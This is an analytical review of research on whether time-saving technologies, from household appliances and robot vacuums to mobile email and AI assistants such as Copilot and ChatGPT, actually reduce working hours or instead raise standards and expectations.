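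The science of disease began to change well before electric appliances. After 1815, sanitary reformers started using statistics to connect dirt with disease. In the 1850s Snow and Budd showed that water carried cholera and typhoid, and in 1878 investigators identified milk as a carrier of diphtheria by comparing cases with milk delivery routes. Germ theory then explained these patterns. Birth rates were also falling, and Mokyr suggests that mothers with fewer children worried more about each child's health.

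If Mokyr is right, comparing hours before and after the machines arrived is misleading. Suppose a family does 50 hours of housework a week. It learns about germs and decides it needs twice as much washing and cleaning, but it also gets machines that halve the time each task takes. The family still does 50 hours, so a comparison of the two periods would show a rebound of 100% and suggest that the machines had saved nothing. But without them, the family would have had to work 100 hours to meet its new standard or live with more dirt than it now thought safe. At that standard, the machines saved 50 hours a week. In the formula used for the email worker, *A* has doubled because the family learned about germs, and *e* is zero.

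This is also an odd preference shift, because the family's standard of cleanliness has changed but it always wanted healthy children. Mokyr prefers to explain the new standard by what families learned, because he thinks changes in taste are a weak basis for explaining large historical changes, whereas there is good evidence that people's knowledge changed. He admits that it's hard to tell a family that has learned about germs from one that has simply come to like a clean house.

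His argument has other limits. The key quantities in his model, such as how much a housewife in 1910 thought an hour of dusting would do for her children, can't be measured from the historical record. Ordinary families were also still learning about hygiene and nutrition while they were buying appliances between 1900 and 1950, so the two influences can't be separated using national totals.

Frightening messages about germs may also have led families to clean more than their health required. The people who believed in the cleaning weren't always the ones who did it. Women spent the most time on it, whether or not the benefit to them was worth it.

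### Comparing households in the same year

Comparisons across decades are weak evidence because incomes, medicine, family size and attitudes all changed along with the machines. In *Appliances and their impact*, Bittman, Rice and Wajcman (2004) pointed out that neither side in the dispute had direct data on who owned which appliances, and that researchers had used the passage of time as a stand-in. They instead used Australia's 1997 Time Use Survey, which recorded both how people spent their time and which appliances they had at home, to compare households with and without a given machine. They found that appliances rarely reduced women's unpaid work and that some were associated with more of it.

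Gershuny replied the same year in *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work* (2004). He accused them of treating differences between households as if they were changes over time. Suppose a family of six would spend ten hours a week washing dishes by hand, and a dishwasher cuts this to seven. A couple next door spends three hours washing by hand. A survey would show the dishwasher owners spending four hours more than their neighbours, although the machine saves them three. Busy families are more likely to buy dishwashers, just as people who send a lot of email are more likely to get an AI assistant. A survey can adjust for family size, but not for everything else that makes a household busy.

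Gershuny's objection is logically sound, but it shows only that a comparison of this kind can't settle whether the Australian appliances saved time.

The same difficulty affects newer and larger surveys. Assaad and Ragab used a 2023 survey in Egypt in which interviewers took each person through the previous day, from waking up to going to bed. They had data on 12,979 married women, and they adjusted for education, age, income, family members and many features of the neighbourhood. Women in homes with a cooker or stove spent about 38 minutes a day less on cooking, cleaning, shopping and similar work than women in homes without one. Here is how the estimates for several appliances compare:

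| Appliance | Share of households that own one | Difference in married women's daily housework |
|---|---|---|
| Cooker or stove | 94.5% | 38 minutes less |
| Vacuum cleaner | 22.4% | 10 minutes less |
| Automatic washing machine | 32.9% | No clear difference |
| Microwave | 12.9% | 15 minutes more |
| Dishwasher | 1.7% | 22 minutes more (weak evidence) |

The stove result is not a clear saving, because only seven of the minutes are in cooking, while 23 are in cleaning. Perhaps homes without a proper stove get dirtier, but nearly every Egyptian household has one, so those without are probably unusual in other ways too. Assaad and Ragab suggest that the odd results for microwaves and dishwashers come from low ownership. That can explain the dishwasher result, but the microwave estimate is about three times its margin of statistical error, so I suspect Gershuny's problem more than chance.

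Following the same households over time is a better approach. It avoids the dishwasher problem because a large family is compared with itself. *The Effects of Time-Saving Technology Use on Household Time Allocation* (Komatsu, 2026) used a Japanese panel survey to compare households before and after they started using a robot vacuum cleaner, allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given year. Housework time fell, mainly among married women, and sleep didn't change significantly. Married women who used the robots were also more likely to be in the workforce, but some women may have bought a robot because they had just found a job and had less time to clean.

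### Robot vacuums and cleaner floors

Two small studies of robot vacuums looked at standards as well as time.

Hertzum's three-week diary study, *Inferior, yet Transformative* (2024), compared people's experiences of robot and manual vacuum cleaners. On seven of nine surfaces, the robots did worse or couldn't clean at all, yet they "appear to escalate cleanliness standards". *Sustainability at Home*, also by Hertzum, describes what seems to be the same study, with 24 participants in France, the Netherlands and Portugal who owned 36 vacuum cleaners, only eight of them robots. The finding about standards is tentative because participants described machines they already had, so there was no record of their standards before the robot arrived.

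The British trial by Vrain and colleagues did include a baseline measurement. Its ten households initially spent an average of 52 minutes a week cleaning their floors. After 15 to 18 months, the residents' own cleaning time was still 31% below that baseline, but total cleaning time, including the robot's, was 44% above it.

The residents' time savings exclude the time they spent tidying up for the robot and freeing it when it got stuck. One couple went from spending three minutes a week cleaning their floors to less than one, but in one week of the trial one of them also spent more than two hours supervising the robot and standing by to untangle rugs from its rollers.

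Vrain and Wilson report in *Energy Demand Detectives* that the households' expectations of cleanliness rose during the trial. One participant said that clean floors made the stairs and other areas look dirtier. Feeling a need to "keep up", this person dusted and wiped the skirting boards while the robot ran. Counting only the time spent on floors would have shown a saving but missed this extra work.

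It's less clear that the higher expectations lasted. By the follow-up, four of the ten households were no longer using a robot, in three cases because of renovations, a house move or a breakdown. These four provide a rough, accidental withdrawal test. If the robot had permanently raised their standards, they should have been cleaning more by hand than before the trial, but their cleaning time had returned to its old level or fallen below it. It therefore seems more likely that they had responded to cleaning being easier than that their preferences had changed for good. However, this evidence comes from only four households recalling a single week, which could easily miss the big monthly clean.

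## Did email and smartphones make people expect to be always available?

A worker who answers an email at nine in the evening shows the sender that they can be reached then, and the sender may start to count on it. A communication tool can therefore raise what other people expect of its user, even if the user's own preferences never change. A robot vacuum cleaner is different because nobody outside the house has to know that the family owns one.

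Researchers could watch this happen when professionals began carrying devices for email away from their desks. The best known was the BlackBerry, which had two million users by November 2004.

### How being able to reply became having to reply

*Crackberries*, by Mazmanian, Orlikowski and Yates, reported on 69 interviews, most of them at a small venture capital firm and a law firm with 270 lawyers. The BlackBerry users liked monitoring work from a distance and catching problems early, and they said the devices relieved stress and gave them more control. They didn't feel that their BlackBerries were electronic leashes, as critics had called mobile phones.

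They also expected other people to read their messages within hours, and they felt growing pressure to be available themselves, but they thought this pressure had nothing to do with how they used their own devices. Their spouses were less enthusiastic, because being able to leave the office early did little for the family if the person who came home spent the evening looking at a screen.

In *The Autonomy Paradox*, Mazmanian, Orlikowski and Yates (2013) found that mobile email gave professionals flexibility and peace of mind in the short term, but that as they all used it, they came to expect more availability from one another. People who had chosen to work anywhere and at any time ended up working everywhere and all the time. They described each decision to check their email as a sign of their autonomy, but together these decisions made it harder for them to disconnect.

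Suppose the email worker starts answering messages at nine in the evening to have a clear morning. This helps the worker and pleases a colleague who gets an early answer. The colleague then starts sending questions in the evening, because they now get answers. Others do the same, and soon the team is settling small matters overnight. Anyone who waits until morning misses the discussion. Answering at nine no longer gives the worker a clear morning, because the evening replies have brought in more messages, but going back to the old routine would let people down.

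The worker in this example would still like a free evening and a clear morning, but *availability* has changed, and the worker unintentionally helped to change it. Preferences may also have shifted, since the professionals interviewed said their own expectations of responsiveness had risen along with other people's.

The interviews can't show how much of this the device caused. Lawyers and venture capitalists had demanding clients before they had BlackBerries, and Mazmanian et al. describe the paradox as partly a conflict between wanting autonomy and being committed to clients and colleagues. A clerk with fixed shifts might carry the same device and hardly use it for work after hours.

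### Do senders really want an answer that fast?

People who feel pressure to answer a work email right away may be wrong about what the sender wants. Giurge and Bohns (2021), in *You Don't Need to Answer Right Away!*, tested this in eight experiments with 4,004 participants. They randomly assigned people to think about either receiving or sending a work email. Receivers rated how much the sender expected an immediate answer, and senders rated how much they expected one, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much).

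| Participants | Email they thought about | Receivers' estimate | Senders' own expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 739 employees in Spain | Real non-urgent emails outside working hours | 3.64 | 2.63 |
| 251 people recruited online | Imagined non-urgent email in the evening | 4.01 | 3.19 |
| 603 US full-time employees | Imagined weekend email, urgent or not | 4.87 | 4.27 |
| 411 US full-time employees | Imagined non-urgent email, evening or daytime | 3.73 | 3.22 |

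Across all the experiments, receivers overestimated senders' expectations by about 0.54 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary.) The gap appeared for both urgent and non-urgent messages. In the two experiments with the largest US samples of non-urgent emails, it was wider outside working hours than during them, but in an earlier experiment it was about the same.

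Giurge and Bohns attribute the gap to what people focus on in each role. A sender is thinking about the content of the message and may be glad to have it off their list, while a receiver is thinking about how a slow reply will look. Many workplaces treat a fast reply as a sign of commitment, and people tend to overestimate how harshly others will judge them for falling short.

If this is right, a standard can rise without anybody wanting it to. A worker answers an email at nine at night because they think the sender is waiting. The sender expected an answer the next day, but learns that this colleague answers at night. After enough of these exchanges, the sender may come to expect replies at night, as the worker had wrongly assumed from the start. The experiments didn't follow anyone for long enough to see whether this happens.

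The size of the mistake is uncertain. The senders and receivers were different people who weren't writing to each other, and most of them were imagining the email. A sender may also sincerely say there's no hurry and still think better of a colleague who answers within ten minutes. The BlackBerry users, after all, admitted that they expected others to read their messages within hours. In one supplementary experiment, neutral observers gave answers between those of senders and receivers, so both groups may have been wrong, though the receivers were further off.

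In the last experiment, with 852 participants, some of the emails ended with a note from the sender saying the matter wasn't urgent. For emails outside working hours, the receivers' average fell from 3.82 to 2.97, while the senders' hardly moved, from 2.89 to 2.82, so the gap nearly closed. Everyone in the experiment already knew the message wasn't urgent, so hearing it from the sender seems to have made the difference. The note had no clear effect during working hours, and it didn't clearly reduce how stressful people thought the email would be. Such a note is easier to believe from a colleague than from a manager who decides on promotions.

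### Why a few minutes of email can spoil an evening

Suppose the email worker gets two messages between 7 and 11 p.m. and answers each in two minutes with the assistant's help. A time diary would show at most four minutes of work, but a worker who doesn't know when messages will arrive may have spent all four hours half listening for the phone.

Belkin, Becker and Conroy studied this kind of strain in a survey of 297 working adults. Their main finding, according to Lehigh University's *The Negative Impact of After-Hours Work Email*, was that people whose employers expected them to be available after hours found it harder to detach from work and felt more exhausted. Becker called the cause "anticipatory stress", which can arise even when there are no emails to deal with, according to Virginia Tech's *Expectations for employees to check email after hours can cause burnout* (2016).

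Later studies more carefully separated the expectation of monitoring email from email use itself. In *Killing Me Softly*, Becker, Belkin and colleagues (2019) measured whether employees believed their organisation expected them to monitor work messages outside working hours. They surveyed 108 working adults repeatedly, 138 employees and their partners, and 162 adults twice. Employees who felt this expectation more strongly were more anxious about email, and this anxiety was associated with poorer health and less satisfying relationships. Their partners' health and satisfaction suffered too.

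Becker and colleagues argue that being expected to watch for messages wears people down differently from a heavy workload. A person can finish a report and stop thinking about it, but watching for messages has no end point, so part of the person's attention stays on work during dinner even if nothing arrives.

None of these studies randomly assigned people to employers with different expectations, so they can't rule out other causes. A tense period at work could make a person anxious and also lead the employer to expect more. The repeated surveys compare people with themselves, so an anxious temperament can't explain their results, but a tense period at work still could.

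These findings and those of Giurge and Bohns can both be true, even though Becker and colleagues found that employees' beliefs corresponded to what their managers expected. Employees with demanding managers may correctly sense that they face more pressure than employees with relaxed ones, while both groups overestimate that pressure by about the same amount.

Barley, Meyerson and Grodal (2011) give another reason to doubt that working time is the main problem in *E-mail as a Source and Symbol of Stress*. The more time people spent on email, the more overloaded they felt, but the study found no evidence that working time accounted for this. However, people felt better able to cope the more messages they got through.

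They concluded that email had partly become a symbol of overload. People blamed it for a general feeling of having too much to do, which distracted them from other causes. A worker with six hours of meetings and 40 unread messages sees the messages at the end of the day, even if the meetings are the reason they went unread. This is a problem for any study that asks people whether email stresses them, including several of those above. It also means that answering email faster might leave much of the overload in place.

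### What happens when people cut back on email?

*A Pace Not Dictated by Electrons* (Mark, Voida and Cardello, 2012) reports a study similar to the thought experiment of taking the email worker's assistant offline for a week, except that participants gave up email itself. The 13 participants were scientists, managers and administrators at a large American research organisation. They worked normally for at least three days, then went five working days without email. A filter hid new messages, and the participants agreed not to send any, though they could still read old ones. Software recorded each time they switched between windows on their computers, and a researcher sat with them for a full day in each phase.

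The 13 participants switched windows about 37 times an hour with email and about 18 times without it. All of them switched less often without email, and their average time in each window rose from 76 to 132 seconds. This is a large change in intensity, although window switches are a rough measure of it, and the researchers didn't test whether people got more done.

The evidence on stress is weaker. The participants wore heart monitors, because the heartbeat varies less when a person is under stress, but technical problems left usable data from only seven people. Their heart rates varied more without email, which suggests less stress, though the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.065). Nearly all the participants said in interviews that their pace had become more relaxed, but their end-of-day questionnaires on time pressure, effort and frustration showed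 no significant change.

All the participants were volunteers, and the email-free days always came second, so some of the benefit may have come from novelty. The participants also knew the break from email would last only a week.

The experiment is most useful for distinguishing people's own habits from other people's expectations. Participants checked their email habitually at the start, but by the fifth day they rarely tried. Their colleagues still had email, and expected them to be on it as much as before. About half the participants felt isolated, and one disliked knowing that messages were arriving "'cause there's the expectation that you're on email". Participants named the norm of replying quickly as a main reason email was a burden. One woman came in two hours later than her colleagues and found that they wanted answers to their early messages as soon as she arrived.

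Another participant, a laboratory scientist, regularly got urgent tasks by email from his superiors, which made it hard to run experiments without interruption. During the email-free week the tasks stopped, even though his superiors could have phoned or walked down the hall. He concluded that the tasks hadn't been important or that his superiors had found the information themselves.

In terms of the rebound effect, people made these requests because doing so took little effort. A manager who spends 20 seconds writing one may cause an hour of work for someone else. The housewife with a washing machine ended up doing more work herself, but here the extra work falls on the person who receives the request. Giurge and Bohns cite an estimate that about a third of work emails ask the recipient to do something. A tool that makes such emails easier to write could save every sender time and still lengthen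 the day for the people who have to act on them.

The requests may have had value despite the superiors' silence. Mark and colleagues also surveyed 36 of the participants' coworkers, whose stress and productivity didn't change significantly. These coworkers may have found it harder to get the information they needed, but the evidence wasn't statistically clear.

Kushlev and Dunn (2015), in *Checking email less frequently reduces stress*, tried a milder change with more people. They asked 124 adults to check their email three times a day for one week, with the mailbox closed and alerts off the rest of the time, and to check it as often as they could for another week. A random half did the restricted week first, so that the order wouldn't affect the comparison.

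The participants checked their email about 4.7 times a day in the restricted week and 12.5 times in the other week, compared with 15.5 before the study. They received and answered about the same number of messages in both weeks, but they felt less distracted and had lower daily stress in the restricted week.

In Kushlev and Dunn's study, daily stress averaged 1.46 in one condition and 1.55 in the other, on a scale from 0 to 4. They report this effect as d = 0.37, which would normally mean that the averages were 0.37 standard deviations apart, but the gap is only about 0.16 standard deviations when measured against the differences between people. When participants looked back over each week as a whole, they rated the two weeks equally stressful. The researchers also tested many outcomes and acknowledge that the effect on daily stress could be due to chance.

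About two-thirds of the participants were students, and everyone in the study needed some freedom to decide when to check their email. This would rule out, for example, a junior lawyer whose client expects immediate replies. Participants changed only their own behaviour, and Kushlev and Dunn couldn't control what the people around them expected. They suggest that the benefits might be greater if a whole team or company changed at once.

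### Did the working day get longer?

British time diaries show little sign that work spread further into the rest of people's lives as smartphones became common. *Have Mobile Devices Changed Working Patterns in the 21st Century?* (Mullan and Wajcman, 2019) compares diaries from 2000, before smartphones, with diaries from 2015, when most people had one. The comparison should have shown a change if email and smartphones had turned evenings into working time. Wajcman had also worked on the Australian appliance study, in which diaries also failed to show what many people assumed a technology had done.

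This is important evidence against the idea that mobile email simply made people work longer. But the national diaries cover all kinds of workers, while the BlackBerry studies concentrated on lawyers and investors. A large change in a few professions might barely move the national average.

Diaries also record poorly the short bursts of work that phones make possible. The British diaries divide the day into ten-minute slots, so someone who checks their work email ten times in an evening, for 30 seconds each time, may not write down any work. And as with appliances, comparing two years can't show what would have happened without the technology. Some people may have used their phones to finish at home what they would once have stayed late to do. Their hours would then be the same, even if colleagues could now reach them all evening.

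So people can feel more pressed without working longer, and the smaller studies suggest several ways this happens. People without email switched windows half as often during a working day of ordinary length. People who checked their email less often reported slightly less stress while handling the same number of messages. Employees who felt obliged to monitor their email were more anxious, which the researchers attribute to the obligation itself, beyond any effect of time spent on email. However, these studies lasted days or weeks, and none shows that people in general feel more rushed than they did before smartphones.

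Suppose the assistant saves the email worker 40 minutes during the day, and the worker spends four minutes answering messages at night. The worker has gained 36 minutes. Whether they would call that a gain on reflection depends on how they feel about never quite being able to put the phone away in the evening.

### Rules for one person and rules for a group

A worker who wants a free evening can easily turn off notifications, which deals with their own habit of checking. But colleagues don't know that the worker has stopped, and may read the silence as a lack of commitment. One of the people who gave up email for a week said that doing so marks you as the one person who isn't "plugged in". The worker who acts alone therefore takes all the risk, and colleagues who might also like a free evening don't get one.

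If a team has a rule that nobody answers messages after seven, colleagues can't infer anything about a person from their waiting until morning to reply. Team members also stop teaching each other to expect evening replies.

The management scholar Perlow tried such a rule with teams at the Boston Consulting Group, where consultants were used to being on call for clients. Each consultant had to take a regular period off every week, such as one evening, while teammates covered for them. This meant planning ahead and sharing information that one person might otherwise have kept. In *Making Time Off Predictable—and Required* (2009), Perlow and Porter reported that consultants on these teams were more satisfied with their jobs and their work-life balance than consultants on other teams.

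It was important that the evening off was compulsory, because otherwise an ambitious consultant could have impressed the client by giving it up, and the others would soon have felt they had to do the same. But the teams also met regularly to talk about how the work was going, and it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from those conversations. The rule also changed only one evening a week.

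Some governments have tried to set limits by law. Since 2017, France has required companies with at least 50 employees to negotiate with workers' representatives about a right to disconnect. If they can't agree, the employer has to write a policy. The law doesn't set an hour after which email must stop, so its effect on workers depends heavily on the company. According to Lehigh University, Belkin thought the French approach could help employees' emotional health because her survey had linked exhaustion to employers' expectations.

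Australia's law gives individual employees the right to refuse to monitor, read or answer messages outside working hours, unless the refusal is unreasonable. It took effect for larger employers in August 2024 and for small businesses a year later. Whether a refusal is unreasonable depends on factors such as the reason for the message, the worker's role and whether they are paid for being available. Employers may still send the messages.

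The Australian right protects employees who refuse, but each employee still has to decide to refuse, and one who believes that quick replies lead to promotion may never do so. The French approach comes closer to a rule for the group, at least in companies where the negotiations produce one. Either law might also help by changing what people assume. If receivers overestimate how quickly senders want an answer, a well-known law under which they needn't answer could partly correct that mistake, even if nobody takes a case to court.

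Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, surveyed workers in Belgium, France, Italy and Spain for *Right to disconnect* (2023). Workers in companies with a right-to-disconnect policy reported a better work-life balance than those in companies without one. As with the families who bought dishwashers, the two groups may have differed from the start, because a company that already respects its employees' evenings will find it easier to adopt such a policy.

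A group doesn't necessarily need the same hours for everyone. *Avoiding the trap of constant connectivity* describes a three-year study of a footwear manufacturer that gave mobile email to employees in two different occupations. In one group, people assumed everyone used email in much the same way, and they came to expect more and more access to each other and lost personal time. In the other, people assumed their colleagues' habits would differ, and they developed norms that kept the flexibility of mobile email without the constant connection. The second group presumably had less reason to treat one person's quick reply at night as the standard for the rest.

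## Do people who use AI work fewer hours?

There is good evidence that AI saves people time on particular tasks, but little evidence that it shortens their working day. Most of the studies cover chatbots and drafting tools from 2023 to mid-2025, which were much more like the email worker's assistant than the agents of late 2026. The studies measure time in very different ways, from payroll records to browsing histories, which explains some of the differences in their results.

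### Less time on email, but not in meetings

Microsoft ran a real experiment similar to the email example. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months. A random half got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside Microsoft's email, document and meeting programs, and the rest worked as before. Random assignment meant that busy or enthusiastic people couldn't skew the comparison by choosing the tool first. Microsoft's software logged how long everyone spent in each program.

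| Weekly measure | Before the trial | Effect of having access | Estimated effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Hours on email outside working hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Email conversations answered | 13.6 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Hours in video meetings | 5.2 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Hours in Word | 1.6 | No clear change | No clear change |

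The 1.3 hours is an average that includes people who hardly used the tool. The median worker with access used it in only 39% of the weeks. To estimate the effect on regular users, meaning those who used it in at least half the weeks, the researchers in effect divided the 1.3 hours by the share of people who became regular users because they had access, about 36%. This gives a saving of 3.6 hours, or 31%. The method attributes the whole saving to regular users, so 3.6 hours is too high if occasional users also saved time. In another version of the abstract, Dillon and colleagues report 6,000 workers and a saving of 3 hours, or 25%.

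The workers answered about as many conversations as before, so there was little or no rebound. They resemble the worker in the email example who sticks to 20 replies and keeps the saved time. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, a companion report by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), says the replies also went out somewhat faster, though this difference isn't statistically clear in the main paper. Nobody recorded what the emails said, so the replies may have become longer or better, but if they did, the higher standard didn't use up all the saved time.

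The measured saving may be a little too large. The software counted people as doing email until they had gone 15 minutes without opening another message, so someone who glanced at a message every ten minutes could be recorded as doing email all morning. Regular Copilot users grouped their email into fewer sessions, which would reduce the measured time even if they spent just as long reading.

Meetings didn't get shorter, although workers used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. Dillon and colleagues suggest two explanations. Better notes and summaries may make meetings more useful, so people move more work into them, which would be a rebound. Or meetings may stay the same length because nobody can shorten one alone. They favour the second, because the kinds of meetings people attended hardly changed either. A Gallup survey fits this pattern. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the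 Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that frequent AI users spend less time searching and writing, but most see no change in how much they collaborate.

The trial didn't measure total working hours, so we don't know whether anyone worked less. Regular users spent about 50 minutes less a week on email outside working hours, nearly a quarter of the time they saved. During the working day, they also gained almost four hours a week in email-free blocks of at least half an hour. The researchers call this concentration time, but a long lunch break would also fit their definition.

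A bigger limitation for the question of rising standards is that most of the participants' close colleagues didn't have Copilot. Each firm could buy only 300 licences, and the median participant had just one close colleague with access. The BlackBerry users came to expect more of one another once they all had the device. In this trial, most colleagues were still writing email without Copilot and had little reason to expect more from the few who had it. Participants with more Copilot users around them saved about as much time as the others, but even in that half of the sample, only 37% of close colleagues had access on average.

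### No change in paid hours in Denmark

Danish records give a better idea of what happens to total hours. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 workers in late 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots can do a lot, such as accounting, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to government records of each person's pay and hours. They then compared how pay and hours changed for chatbot users and non-users in the same occupation after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

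People who used AI chatbots did not work fewer hours. The estimates rule out an average effect on recorded hours of more than 2%, or about 45 minutes in Denmark's usual 37-hour week. Hours did not change even for people who used chatbots every day and reported large time savings.

Without the earlier records, a simple comparison of users and non-users would have been misleading. Users earned about 4% more than similar non-users, or 9% more if their employers encouraged chatbots, but they had already earned that much more before ChatGPT existed.

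Salaried workers' recorded hours are probably close to the hours in their contracts, so someone who finishes at three every afternoon and someone who answers messages until ten at night could have the same record. Payroll data also can't show whether people work faster, take fewer breaks or do better work.

Comparing users with non-users would also miss any change in hours that AI caused equally in both groups. Chatbots did create work for some people who didn't use them. 4% of non-users reported new workloads, as did 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot, mostly because they had to deal with their students' AI use. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore also checked the 11 occupations as a whole. Those occupations' share of all hours worked in Denmark stayed at about 20%, so there is no sign of a general rise or fall in paid hours either.

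### What people do with the saved minutes

When Humlum and Vestergaard asked chatbot users what they did with the time they saved, 85% said they spent it on other job tasks. About 30% said they spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. Some people must have given more than one answer, since the figures add up to more than 100%.

Filling the saved time with other tasks is a form of work intensification, but the day may not feel harder. A teacher who spends less time writing worksheets and more time talking to pupils may prefer the change. The 30% who put the saved time back into the same task are the most likely to have raised their standards, but they may instead have done more of the task to the same standard.

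Korean workers seem to have kept more of the saved time for themselves. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 workers in May and June 2025. They asked separately about total hours at work and hours actually worked, excluding breaks and idle time. They also asked how AI had changed the time workers' main tasks took, and how much workers now produced relative to an earlier output of 100.

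People who had used AI for work in the past week reported a 3.8% cut in working time. For someone who works 40 hours, this is about an hour and a half a week. About half saved no time, while a few reported savings of more than 20%. The biggest savings came in tasks such as data analysis, at nearly 12%, while a few tasks, including handling customer complaints, took longer.

Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gain mainly as on-the-job leisure, but the rise in that leisure was well under half of the reported saving. The share of work time that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week.

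They also found almost no correlation (0.008) between the time people saved and the change in their output, so people who saved more time didn't tend to produce more than people who saved less. This doesn't mean that output stayed the same, because if every user produced 10% more regardless of how much time they saved, there would still be no correlation. In fact, 36% of users reported producing less than before, often because they weren't used to the tools.

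All of these figures depend on people's estimates of how AI affected their own work. In the studies Ramey reviewed, people overestimated their weekly activities by far more than 3.8%. Random errors would largely average out over thousands of people, but errors caused by a shared belief that AI saves time would not. Humlum and Vestergaard also think their Danish respondents may have overestimated the benefits.

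The two surveys may disagree less than they seem to. A Danish worker who finishes a report 18 minutes early and chats with a colleague before starting the next one might honestly say that the time went into other tasks. The Korean survey could count those minutes because it had a separate question about idle time. It's also possible that Danish workers take less of the saved time as leisure than Korean workers do.

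Whatever people do with the time they save, they seem to value it a little. Suh and Oh found that Korean workers who saved more time became more satisfied with their jobs, even when compared with workers whose output changed by the same amount. But the link is weak. The average time saving of 3.8% goes with a rise in satisfaction of about 0.15 points on a scale from −5 to 5.

### More leisure at home?

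At home, people mostly decide for themselves how much to get done. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) studied browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. They found that adopting ChatGPT increased browsing on leisure sites, such as social media and games, but didn't change the time spent on sites they classed as productive, such as those for education, shopping and job searches.

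Households that take up ChatGPT may have other reasons to browse differently. Someone who has just lost a job might use it to write cover letters and also spend more time online. To get around this, the researchers measured the share of each household's 2021 browsing spent on sites that ChatGPT could largely replace, such as Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet. Households with a larger share were more likely to adopt ChatGPT later, and a job loss in 2024 can't have changed what they did in 2021. Economists call this predictor an instrument. The resulting estimate is right only if 2021 browsing habits affected the later growth in leisure browsing solely through ChatGPT.

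Leisure browsing rose by an estimated 151 log points, which means it multiplied by about 4.5. (A log point is close to 1% for small changes but not for large ones.) A household with half an hour of leisure browsing a day would go to two and a quarter hours.

This number comes from dividing one small difference by another. When two otherwise similar households differed by one standard deviation in the share of their 2021 browsing that ChatGPT could replace, the household with the larger share was only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024, and its leisure browsing grew by about 4% more. The method assumes that the extra 2.5% of households that adopted ChatGPT caused the entire difference in leisure browsing. Dividing about 4% by 2.5% gives an effect of roughly 150 log points per adopter.

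Any mistake in the assumption gets multiplied too. If households that used a lot of study sites in 2021 increased their leisure browsing by an extra 1% for an unrelated reason, such as children finishing school, the estimate would rise by 40 log points. Even without such a mistake, the margin of error runs from an increase of about a tenth to an increase of more than eighteen times. The finding that productive time didn't change is just as uncertain, because the data fit anything from a fall of about 60% to nearly a threefold rise.

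It's also unclear where the extra leisure came from. The estimates show that total time on the computer rose, as it must have if leisure browsing rose and productive browsing stayed the same. The added hours therefore replaced something the records don't cover, such as television, sleep, chores or time on a phone. A family that switched from watching videos on phones to watching them on a laptop would seem to have gained leisure.

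Blank and colleagues think ChatGPT made productive tasks faster, which freed time for leisure. They reason that people who spend longer online normally spend longer on productive sites too. ChatGPT adopters spent longer online but no longer on productive sites, so each task must have taken them less time. Using a model of household choices, they estimate an efficiency gain of 76% to 176%. But nobody counted the tasks households finished. If tasks became faster and people spent just as long on them, they must have done more tasks, like the email worker who goes from 20 replies to 60 and still spends two hours. On that reading, the extra tasks used up about all the time saved, a rebound of about 100%, and the time for leisure came from elsewhere.

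### Evidence that AI lengthens the working day

Some studies find that people who use AI work more. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, used time diaries from the American Time Use Survey, which can include the unpaid evening work that payroll records miss.

The diaries don't show who used AI, so the researchers used *AI exposure*, an estimate of how much AI could affect the tasks in an occupation. They ranked occupations by how much ChatGPT could help with them and compared the changes in working time from 2022 to 2023. Being in an occupation three-quarters of the way up the ranking, rather than a quarter, was associated with 3.75 more hours of work and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure a week.

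This is nearly 11% of the average working week in the sample, and people's own use of ChatGPT is unlikely to have caused it. If a third of workers in the more exposed occupation used ChatGPT in 2023 and nobody in the less exposed one did, each user would have had to work more than 11 extra hours a week to raise the average by 3.75 hours. Employers might also have demanded more from people who didn't use AI, but they would have had to start within about a year of ChatGPT's release.

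Something else may have changed in those occupations. Jiang and colleagues adjusted for changes affecting a whole state or industry in a given year, but this wouldn't remove a change that affected only the desk jobs within an industry. For example, if firms changed their remote work rules in 2023, accountants' hours might shift while warehouse workers' hours at the same companies didn't.

The researchers also analyzed diaries from more than 124,000 people for the whole period from 2004 to 2023. Over this period, the same step up the ranking was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week, or 1.15 more when they compared each occupation with itself over time. Most of these years came before ChatGPT. The measure of exposure for the period compares job descriptions with AI patents, and the researchers' examples of influential patents include Apple's multi-touch gestures and a video doorbell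 company's communication system. The result may therefore reflect computers and smartphones in general more than AI assistants.

The finding is more believable because hours rose after ChatGPT's release only in occupations where the usual week was under 45 hours. People in occupations with longer weeks may have had little time left to give.

The American and Danish results could both be right. The American study's diaries include unpaid work, and it compares whole occupations, so its results could reflect higher demands on both users and non-users. American employers may also find it easier to lengthen the working day. But the Danish study has data on who used chatbots and follows the same people over time, which makes it much better evidence about the effect of using them. I put more weight on it, at least for paid hours.

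The most recent figures come from ActivTrak's *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users*. ActivTrak sells software that companies use to monitor their employees' computer activity. The analysis covered 9,140 knowledge workers and measured the span of their workdays, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026). PCWPlus' *Egy tanulmány szerint több időt tölt munkával, aki rendszeresen AI-t használ*, a Hungarian news report, states that between April and September 2026, workdays at 467 companies averaged 8.4 to 9.1 hours for AI users and 7.6 hours for non-users.

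A workday's span is the time from the first activity to the last, including breaks. Suppose the email worker is at the computer from nine to five and then spends two minutes answering a message at half past six. Those two minutes of work lengthen the span by 90 minutes.

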